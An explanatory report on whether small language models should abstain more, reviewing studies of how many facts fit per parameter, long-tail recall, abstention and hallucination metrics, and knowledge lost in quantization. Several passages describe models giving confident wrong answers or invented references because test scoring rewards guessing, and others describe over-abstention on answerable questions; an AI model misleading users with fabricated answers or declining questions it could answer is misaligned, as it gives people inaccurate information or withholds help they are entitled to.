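# Should smaller language models be trained to abstain more because they can store fewer facts?

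## What does it mean for a small model to abstain more?

Suppose someone asks two language models, one small enough to run on a phone and one that needs a room of servers, to answer from memory what year an obscure provincial museum opened. The large model has stored the year and gives it. The small model has not, so it can either produce a plausible year or reply that it does not know, which researchers call abstaining. Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so they face this choice more often. Whether developers should therefore train them to abstain more depends a good deal on what "more" means.

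A language model stores facts in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. The facts it can recall without documents or tools are its parametric knowledge. A small model usually means one with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. According to *Second Guess* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in such models, they increasingly run on phones and other devices where delay and privacy rule out sending every question to a server. Apple's *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025) describes a typical one, which has 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total.

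The museum's opening year is a long-tail fact, meaning that few training documents state it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for each question in several test sets, the training documents that mention both the thing asked about and the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of its day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

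A subject's fame helps models learn facts about it less than one might expect, because each fact itself has to recur in the training data. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models about 1,300 factual questions. For the most prominent institutions and places in the set, models got the name right 73% of the time on average and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. Thousands of documents mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models also do somewhat worse on museum founding years than the museums' prominence would predict.

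A model that has learned to multiply can work out a product that appears nowhere in its training data, but it can't work out the year a museum opened from general knowledge. General knowledge can narrow the answer to perhaps 500 candidate years, by Li's estimate. Picking the right one still takes about nine bits of information (2⁹ is 512), which the model must have stored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about birthdays, which it classes as arbitrary facts because no pattern in the data leads to the answer. Reasoning can let a model answer many questions from one stored fact, such as a museum's age and the date of its centenary from its opening year. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) states formally that deriving a block of answers from one base fact using known rules reduces the number of independent facts a model must store, but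 doesn't change its memory limit.

Recall and reasoning are less separate than this suggests, because a model can hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with the repeated sentence "Let me think." Its accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the extra text gave the model room for more computation. Recalling related facts before answering helped further, but the final answer was more likely to be wrong when those facts were invented.

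*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the Wikipedia passage leading up to that fact and asking it to finish the statement. In models built to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not stored. So a small model that fails on the museum question might have stored the year but need to think before it can recall it. If it has not stored the year, thinking will rarely help.

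### Which uses depend on recall

Much of the work that small models do requires little stored knowledge. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, lists summarizing, classifying, conversing, composing and revising text, and generating tags as uses for a small model. The facts needed to summarize a page about the museum or rewrite an email are already in the text.

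For open questions, however, the talk warns developers not to rely on the model for facts unless they have checked that it knows the topic. It attributes the model's "limited world knowledge" to its size. Asked in a demonstration for ten popular bagel flavours, the model described a plain bagel as having a lot of toppings. Apple's researcher said this level of knowledge was good enough for a bakery game but not for a bagel encyclopedia, and advised developers who need facts to put verified information in the prompt.

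Calling a tool falls in between. The model detects that it needs information, queries a database or search service, and writes its reply from the results, so it doesn't need to have stored the fact. Apple's 2026 documentation, *Foundation Models*, describes this arrangement, along with passing requests that need more reasoning to a model on a server. But writing the query also takes some knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test of factual recall, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out that a model must understand the acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently, which is hard for a model with little stored knowledge.

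The case for abstaining more therefore applies when someone asks a small model a factual question that the input doesn't answer. Such questions may almost never come up in a summarizing feature, but they could make up a large share of the use of an offline chat assistant.

### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

Abstention here means declining to give a specific answer for lack of knowledge. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is not abstention in this sense, even if the wording is similar. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), "I don't know", "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty count as abstentions, but a direct answer without caveats does not. Under the guidelines of Jackson and colleagues, a reply that says the model doesn't know and then adds that the answer "could have been" one of two people counts as no attempt, even though one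 of the two is correct.

The idea of abstaining predates language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual history, which starts with C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option" and the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. Later work on selective prediction studies how low a system's error rate can go on the questions it answers, and how many questions it must decline to reach that rate.

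Suppose a large and a small model each face the same 100 questions. For each question, the model makes a best guess and gives it a confidence, which for simplicity is either 90% or 20%. Both models use a confidence threshold of 50%, answering above it and abstaining below it.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at 90% confidence (best guess right) | 60 (54) | 20 (18) |
| Questions at 20% confidence (best guess right) | 40 (8) | 80 (16) |
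| Right answers given | 54 | 18 |
| Wrong answers given | 6 | 2 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 80 |
| Attempt rate | 60% | 20% |
| Selective accuracy | 54/60 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Hallucination rate | 6/46 = 13% | 2/82 = 2% |
| Over-abstentions | 8 | 16 |

The attempt rate is the share of questions to which a model gives a specific answer, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Two models with the same selective accuracy would look equally good on that measure alone, even if one answered three times as many questions as the other.

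The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on. Jackson and colleagues define it this way, and also put partly right answers in the denominator. The rate can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. The small model in the table has by far the lower rate, although its confidence is no more trustworthy than the large model's. Its rate is lower because it abstains on so many questions that its two errors are a small share of the denominator.

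Over-abstention means abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. One way to count these cases is to ask each question twice, once with a prompt that permits "I don't know" and once with a prompt that demands an answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes such a pair of prompts for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

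That leaves two properties of the confidence itself, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Both invented models are calibrated, since they are right on 90% of the guesses they make with 90% confidence and 20% of those they make with 20% confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

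A model can have either property without the other. Suppose the small model gave every question a confidence of 34%. It would be calibrated, because 34 of its 100 best guesses are right, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose which questions to answer. Now suppose it gave 99% to the 20 questions in its upper group and 70% to the other 80. It would separate the questions just as well as it did with its original confidences, but it would badly overstate its chances of being right. With the threshold at 50%, it would answer all 100 questions and get 66 wrong.

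Published hallucination and abstention rates can be hard to compare because their denominators can differ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two "mini" models of undisclosed size on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. OpenAI reports the 26% and 75% as hallucination rates, dividing by all questions. The definition in the table divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 33% and 99%. OpenAI's abstention rate is also a share of all questions, whereas *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only questions that call for abstention, and measures over-abstention as the share of answerable questions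 on which the model abstains.

### The argument and three ways to read it

Put as premises, the argument for training small models to abstain more runs like this:

1. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, so it meets more questions whose answers it does not hold.
2. On a question whose answer it does not hold, a model tends to give a confident wrong answer.
3. A wrong answer is worse for the user than an abstention.
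4. So developers should train small models to abstain more.

The claim about storage is the best supported. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Measurements of how many bits a parameter can hold and studies of what a large model loses when developers compress it into a small one are also relevant to this claim.

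Models do tend to give confident wrong answers, especially about founding years. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals, since any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this tendency partly to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher. But the tendency varies widely between models. In Li's tests, when Google's smaller Gemma models failed to supply a rare fact, they answered wrongly 89–97% of the time and abstained otherwise. The rate of wrong answers was 3–4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini, and 98–99% for the older GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of its models, so these may not have equal parameter counts. Still, such a large difference between generations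 from one company seems to come from training, and it means that the second premise can be true of one small model and false of another. The relevant evidence is how often released models abstain, and whether their confidence distinguishes the facts they have stored from those they have not.

The claim that errors are worse than abstentions is a judgement about how much harm each does. OpenAI states it as a general rule. *Second Guess* makes the narrower claim that in fields such as healthcare, a wrong prediction often does more harm than none. In Apple's bakery game, an error that produces an odd bagel might even improve the game. Abstaining also does little harm if the app then searches a database or asks a larger model, but it does more if the user is offline and has no other source of help. The claim therefore depends on evidence about how much usefulness is lost by abstaining and what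 alternatives are available.

Suppose all three premises hold. The conclusion can still mean several things.

It may mean only that a small model should abstain on more questions. In the table, the small model abstains 80 times and the large model 40, although both follow the same rule. The small model stores fewer facts, so its confidence falls below the threshold more often. This reading is hard to dispute as long as the model's confidence separates the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. If it does not, the extra abstentions fall on the wrong questions. There is also some reason to worry that small models do not automatically abstain more when they should. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 models with published weights on questions with documents already retrieved by a search. Answer accuracy rose with parameter count (a rank correlation of 0.60), but the rate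 of correct abstention had no significant association with it (0.21, p = 0.37).

On a stronger reading, a small model should have a higher confidence threshold for answering. If the small model's threshold is raised to 95%, it abstains on all 100 questions, losing 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. Storing fewer facts doesn't justify that, because the usual way to set a threshold starts from how harmful an error would be and doesn't involve parameter count. Overconfidence might justify a higher setting, and *Second Guess* argues that small models need more safeguards because they are more overconfident. In the variant above, where the model reports 70% confidence in guesses that are right 20% of the time, moving the threshold from 50% to 80% restores the behaviour in the table. But this only compensates for the inflated confidence, and the actual chance of being right that the user can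 require for an answer stays the same.

On the last reading, developers need to give small models more abstention training than large ones, or a different kind. If both invented models start out answering every question, the large one gets 38 wrong and the small one gets 66 wrong. Training them to behave as in the table removes 32 wrong answers and 8 right ones from the large model, and 64 wrong answers and 16 right ones from the small model. The small model avoids twice as many errors in total, but both models avoid four errors for each right answer lost. The ratio is the same because the table assumes that both models get 20% of their weak guesses right.

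How much training this takes is a separate question, and OpenAI suggests that the task may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The right training examples also depend on what the model has stored. Teaching "I don't know" as the reply to the museum question suits the phone model, but it would train the large model to withhold an answer it has stored. If both models were trained to reply with the year instead, the phone model might learn to state years it has not stored.

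## How many facts fit in a given number of parameters?

The facts in a released model are hard to count because outsiders rarely know which facts its training data contained or how often each came up. Researchers who want a number therefore train models from scratch on facts they can count, often invented ones, and measure the information in bits. A fact with two equally likely values carries 1 bit, and a museum's opening year carries about 9.

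### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, began by inventing up to 20 million people. Each person got a random name from 160 million possibilities, along with a random pronoun (2 options), birth date (67,200), birth city (200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263). Specifying these six attributes for one person takes 47.6 bits.

A program then wrote a short English biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute. It chose the wording of each sentence at random from 50 templates and shuffled the sentences, so the same biography almost never appeared twice in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone, using a lightly updated version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019. In the main runs, each fact appeared 1,000 times, which they call "exposures".

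To find out how much a model had stored, they looked at the probability it gave to the correct name or value and ignored the filler words in between. A birth city, for example, is worth log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it 1/200 is guessing and has stored none. A model that gives it a probability of one half is one bit short of certainty, so it gets credit for 6.6. Adding this up over all the people and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits stored per parameter:

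R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (log₂ S₀ − L_value)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The two L terms are the model's average shortfall, in bits, on names and on attributes. Knowing which names are in use adds only 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people and 160 million possible names. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, apart from some small terms, a model needs at least this many bits in its weights to predict the facts this well.

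The fullest models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably, by a factor of 1.2, only in models filled to the limit.

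The figure depends heavily on exposure. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture mattered less. At 1,000 exposures, the designs behind the open models LLaMA and Mistral stored about as much as GPT-2. So did a GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, where researchers had thought models keep facts. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral, because those two use a kind of feed-forward layer that takes longer to train.

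Junk data did far more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, who each came up so rarely that the models learned almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. When every useful biography began with a special marker, much as a web address could mark a page from Wikipedia, the loss shrank from twentyfold to twofold. The models learned to favour the marked text without being told what the marker meant.

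### Why other studies get different numbers

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random text instead of facts. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704.

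A model that has memorized a sequence gives its tokens a higher probability, so the sequence can be compressed into fewer bits. Morris and colleagues count these saved bits as memorized. They call this "unintended memorization" to distinguish it from learning general patterns, such as the rules of addition, that also help a model predict text. Random sequences have no patterns, so every bit saved on them must come from memory. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity.

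This method counts partial memory of any token, and the model never has to connect an answer to a question. The biography models had to connect each value to a name and also learn English sentences that didn't count toward their measured capacity. These differences probably explain part of the gap, though neither team tested this. The 2-bit figure is more relevant to a model on a phone that answers questions about, for example, a museum.

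Measured capacity can also be lower than 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers (the standard design for language models) trained on random labels, and found 0.78. Capacity again grew in proportion to model size. That proportionality seems more dependable than the number of bits per parameter, which changes with the task and the training.

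Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted whole facts instead of bits. Their main source was a table of 10 million real companies, with entries such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest set of facts of which it could recall at least 95% exactly. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew linearly with model size. A line through their smaller models, with up to 38 million parameters, also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. (These counts leave out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token.)

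They extrapolated a similar line to Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, and estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes to memorize all of it, or about 67 parameters per fact. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for 100 exposures, 67 parameters could store 67 bits, which is 19 more than all the facts about a synthetic person require. Requiring near-perfect recall of every fact raises the apparent number of parameters needed per fact, and imperfect training may raise it too.

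In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) favour training as the explanation. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier teams, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. They conclude that language models may store substantially more than earlier estimates suggest.

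On a phone, however, every parameter takes up memory, including those in the embedding table. In these experiments each entity had its own row in that table, so the table grew with the number of facts. With 49,920 facts, the most tested, the table held 99% of the parameters, and the rest of the model had only 4,617. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. The result was therefore again about 2 bits, despite a different method and much longer training.

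Lu and colleagues found that models mostly failed to save capacity by deriving facts from one another instead of storing each. Memorizing a company's registration number and the reverse fact (which company has that number) took as much capacity as memorizing two unrelated facts. Memorizing the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them also saved no capacity. Basareh and colleagues got the same result for reversible and two-step facts when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but with fuller tuning, models needed less width for such facts than for random ones. Small models can therefore use such relationships to save capacity, but ordinary training may not get them to do it.

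### What a billion parameters could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. That is enough for 42 million of the synthetic people at about 48 bits each, or slightly fewer if the model must also store their names. It is also enough for about 220 million museum opening years, far more than there are museums. The table takes Allen-Zhu and Li's results for worse conditions and applies them to a model of this size, which is twice as large as the largest they trained.

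| Training data | Exposures per useful fact | Bits per parameter | Synthetic people stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 | 42 million |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 | 21 million |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 16 million |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 | 7 million |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 | 1 million |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 0.5 | 10 million |
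| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | 1 | 21 million |

A real model with 1 billion parameters stores far less of the long tail than the top row suggests. Lu and colleagues found that a model memorized almost none of their facts accurately when it was trained on them for fewer than about 35 passes, and a long-tail fact may appear fewer times than that in real training text. Much of that text is also no use for answering questions, and the model needs the same parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions.

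Adding data can even reduce the total a model memorizes if training time stays the same. One model that Morris and colleagues trained memorized about 3.6 million bits from datasets of moderate size, but only 2 million from their largest, which had 8 million sequences. With the batch size and number of steps they report, the model would have seen each of those sequences about 250 times. They expected the total from the largest dataset to keep rising with longer training.

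Facts also compete with one another. Lu and colleagues found that models are more likely to store frequent facts, and that facts learned later overwrite earlier ones. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, similarly describes how language models progressively forget earlier data unless it is repeated. A fact that appears only twice in a training run is therefore vulnerable to being overwritten or forgotten.

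### What released models recall

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li (a different Li from the co-author of the biography study), tests how many obscure facts models retain in practice. Its 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of 200, from well known to very obscure. Some ask for founding years, and many ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their works. Li used six models of increasing size to set the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it and one with 7.6 billion does not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models could answer.

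Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variation between models (R² = 0.91). The line predicts a score of about 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion and 56% for 100 billion. The gain from a tenfold increase differed between tiers. It was 30 points in the fourth tier and 2 in the seventh.

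#### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can be called small or large depending on which parameters one counts. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters it uses for a given token are called active parameters. Their number largely determines how much computation the model needs, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory it takes up.

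In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge tracks total parameters more closely than the parameters active for each token. Among the 41 such models in Li's fit, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same under controlled conditions. Their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, but stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than ordinary models. A model with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones may therefore run about as fast as a small model but recall facts more like a large one. This helps little on a phone, because all 30 billion parameters have to fit in memory.

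#### No visible gain over time

Newer small models beat older ones of the same size on many tests. According to a published trend called the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the trend applied to recall of obscure facts, scores on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.33) includes zero.

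Li also collected developers' published scores on other tests. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam that mixes knowledge and reasoning, rose by 0.6 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which is purely factual, rose by only 0.03, though only ten models had published SimpleQA scores. Developers have found ways to get more reasoning out of a given number of parameters, but apparently no comparable way to get more recall.

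Like most tests, Li's gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that has stored a fact but abstains scores as if it hadn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that abstaining accounts for much of the drop. The scores also give only a rough estimate of a model's size, with a 90% prediction interval that runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

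The first version of the paper also had errors. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which lost the most points for wrong answers. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because two people or places shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and had known it was premature. He removed the penalty for wrong answers and dropped 89 questions in the revised version, which is the source of the figures above.

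The trend over time stayed flat in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC ran, including comparisons within model families. The original scoring, which deducted points for wrong answers and so favoured models that abstain, showed no progress either. This eases the worry that scoring without a penalty hides progress by newer models that know more but abstain more. A flat trend doesn't prove that progress is impossible, because developers may have put little effort into obscure facts.

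### Invented references from small models

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested recall of a different kind of fact by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The study roughly estimated how often each topic appears in training data from the number of published works on it, which ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change. An automated service checked the title, authors, year and other details of nearly 9,000 references. Each reference got a score between 0 and 1 that combined accuracy with relevance to the topic.

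For 16 models of known size, none of them a mixture of experts, the scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out flat, climbs and flattens again:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation, and size accounts for most of that.

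Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts overlap and interfere. In this account, more parameters reduce the interference, and more frequent mentions of a concept strengthen its signal. They say their data fit this account but also fit others. Their evidence is correlational and covers only scholarly references in English.

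The models at the bottom of the curve produced references with the right form but few facts. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. The prompt asked for ten references and nothing else, which discouraged models from replying that they could give fewer, so the results show what small models produce when they have to answer.

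Larger models also recalled less well-known works. Among the references that the service verified, the typical paper recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters.

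### Is storage or exposure the limit?

A small model might lack a museum's opening year because it has too little capacity to store it, or because the year rarely appeared in its training data. Developers can fix the second problem by repeating the fact more often during training, with little effect on the model's other facts. But if capacity is the limit, each new fact displaces something else.

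Whether a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training data. Li found that models recalled the founding years of journals about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence on Wikipedia would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. A founding year takes up as much space for a town as for a journal, so storage can't explain the gap. Li attributes it to records of journal articles being full of dates, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. The models also had good knowledge of computer scientists behind a widely used tool, even those with few citations, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

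Lack of room is also a poor explanation for some of the facts that larger models miss. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which failed to store 23% of Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts, could hold 54 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. The model had room for all of that, at least before counting the rest of its training data.

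Capacity is more likely to limit the smallest models. The Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters could hold at most 2 billion bits, so if Wikipedia and the textbooks contain anywhere near 14 billion bits, most of that can't fit, however often the model sees it. Its 85% failure rate on the same Wikipedia facts is consistent with this. Li's results also suggest a capacity limit, since recall has risen steadily with size but has not improved over almost three years of new training methods.

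But some of the advantage of size may come from exposure. According to the research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. Ten documents about a museum might therefore be enough for a large model and too few for a small one, even if the small one has space left. *Position* reports that what a model memorizes depends partly on its remaining capacity, its command of language and the other data competing for the same space. It also reports that models absorb text best 10–20% of the way into training, although they have more unused capacity before that. Small models have less room in total, and they probably also need more repetitions to fill it.

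Better data can help with both. The experiments with junk suggest removing text that has no useful facts, or marking the sources that do. Rewording facts helps too, because a model that sees a fact in only one form wastes some capacity on memorizing the sentence. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, the trained model's capacity for facts hardly changed, although the text was 40 times as long. Among released models with equal parameter counts, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen3, Smith and colleagues found gaps of up to 0.23 in reference quality.

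How much a developer can achieve with better data depends on how many rare facts the model needs to know. Suppose it is for an offline guide to 100,000 museums and must know the year each one opened. At a generous 50 bits per museum, the years take up 5 million bits, or 0.25% of what a 1-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. If each fact takes a 20-token sentence, showing the model every fact 1,000 times takes 2 billion tokens. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the extra training would be small by comparison.

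Teaching a model all 15 billion facts in Wikidata with the same recipe would take 300 trillion tokens, 20 times that model's training data. Storing them would take about 68 billion parameters even at 9 bits per fact, and Lu and colleagues estimate that it would take 1 trillion. Developers can choose which rare facts a small model learns, but a small general assistant will still lack most of them.

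## What factual knowledge is lost in distillation, pruning and quantization?

Developers make many small models from large ones. They can store each weight with fewer bits (quantization), delete some weights (pruning), or train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" (distillation), and they often combine these methods. Quantization keeps the number of weights the same, while pruning and distillation usually reduce it.

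There are reasons to expect compressed models to lose long-tail facts first. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe how weakly training stores these facts. A rare fact causes only occasional adjustments to the weights, and more common material often overwrites them. Interference between overlapping concepts also affects rare facts most. A slight disturbance to the weights might therefore erase a museum's opening year but not the capital of France. Experiments on compressed models only partly support this expectation.

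### Quantization

A weight in a released model usually takes 16 bits. Storing it in 8 bits leaves 256 possible values, and storing it in 4 bits leaves 16. Quantization software typically divides the weights into groups (of 128, for example), gives each group its own scale and rounds each weight to one of the available values. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.

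Allen-Zhu and Li quantized the models they had trained on invented biographies. At 8 bits per weight, even the models that stored the most facts still held 2 bits of facts per parameter. At 4 bits per weight, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. They used only one quantization package, based on the common GPTQ method, and suggest that developers may need to build the rounding into training to get good 4-bit models.

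Released models seem to lose much less at 4 bits. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 9,696 prompts, such as "the capital of [country] is", before and after quantization. At 8 bits, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. At 4 bits, two common methods lowered the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which started at 63% and 73%, by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Llama 3 8B fell further, from 78% to 72%. One 4-bit GPTQ version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored only 25%, although GPTQ lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy by only about 3 points.

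The difference from the biography experiments may be partly due to the kind of fact tested. Allen-Zhu and Li filled their models with random facts until no more would fit, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' prompts are about well-known things. In Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy fell more on facts that a model already recalled less reliably. The smaller Qwen still named every capital city at 4 bits, but its accuracy on the mothers of well-known people fell from 39% to between 32% and 34%.

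Apart from the broken version, the two Qwen models lost about the same amount, so these results barely support Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that smaller models lose more. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) provide better evidence in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, using the quantized versions that people download to run at home. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous", and checked the definitions against lists of accepted synonyms.

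At 4 bits, no model with 1 billion parameters or more lost a significant number of definitions, but two of the three smaller models lost 8% and 13%. The 4-bit version tested is the one that the popular program Ollama downloads by default for several of these models. At about 2.6 bits, the damage depended heavily on size. Seven models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their definitions, while most of the larger ones lost 14% or less. The exceptions included one model with 3.8 billion parameters that lost 43%, and three versions with 3 to 4 billion parameters that stopped working completely.

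The small models often kept using words they could no longer define. Before quantization, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly described a dirge as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits, it replied that "dirge" was not a recognized English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use the word in a sentence, it wrote, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A user who saw only fluent sentences would have little warning that the model could no longer define the word.

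The usual quality checks are also poor at detecting this loss. Developers often judge a quantized model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. In two of Singh and colleagues' models, 2.6-bit quantization raised perplexity by 45% and 48%, but the first model lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%.

#### Are rare facts the first to go?

Singh and colleagues repeated the test with 100 common words. At low precision, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost a larger share of the rare words than of the common ones, and the difference was significant for six of them. The smallest model, stored at 3 bits, lost 47% of its rare-word definitions and about 3% of its common-word definitions.

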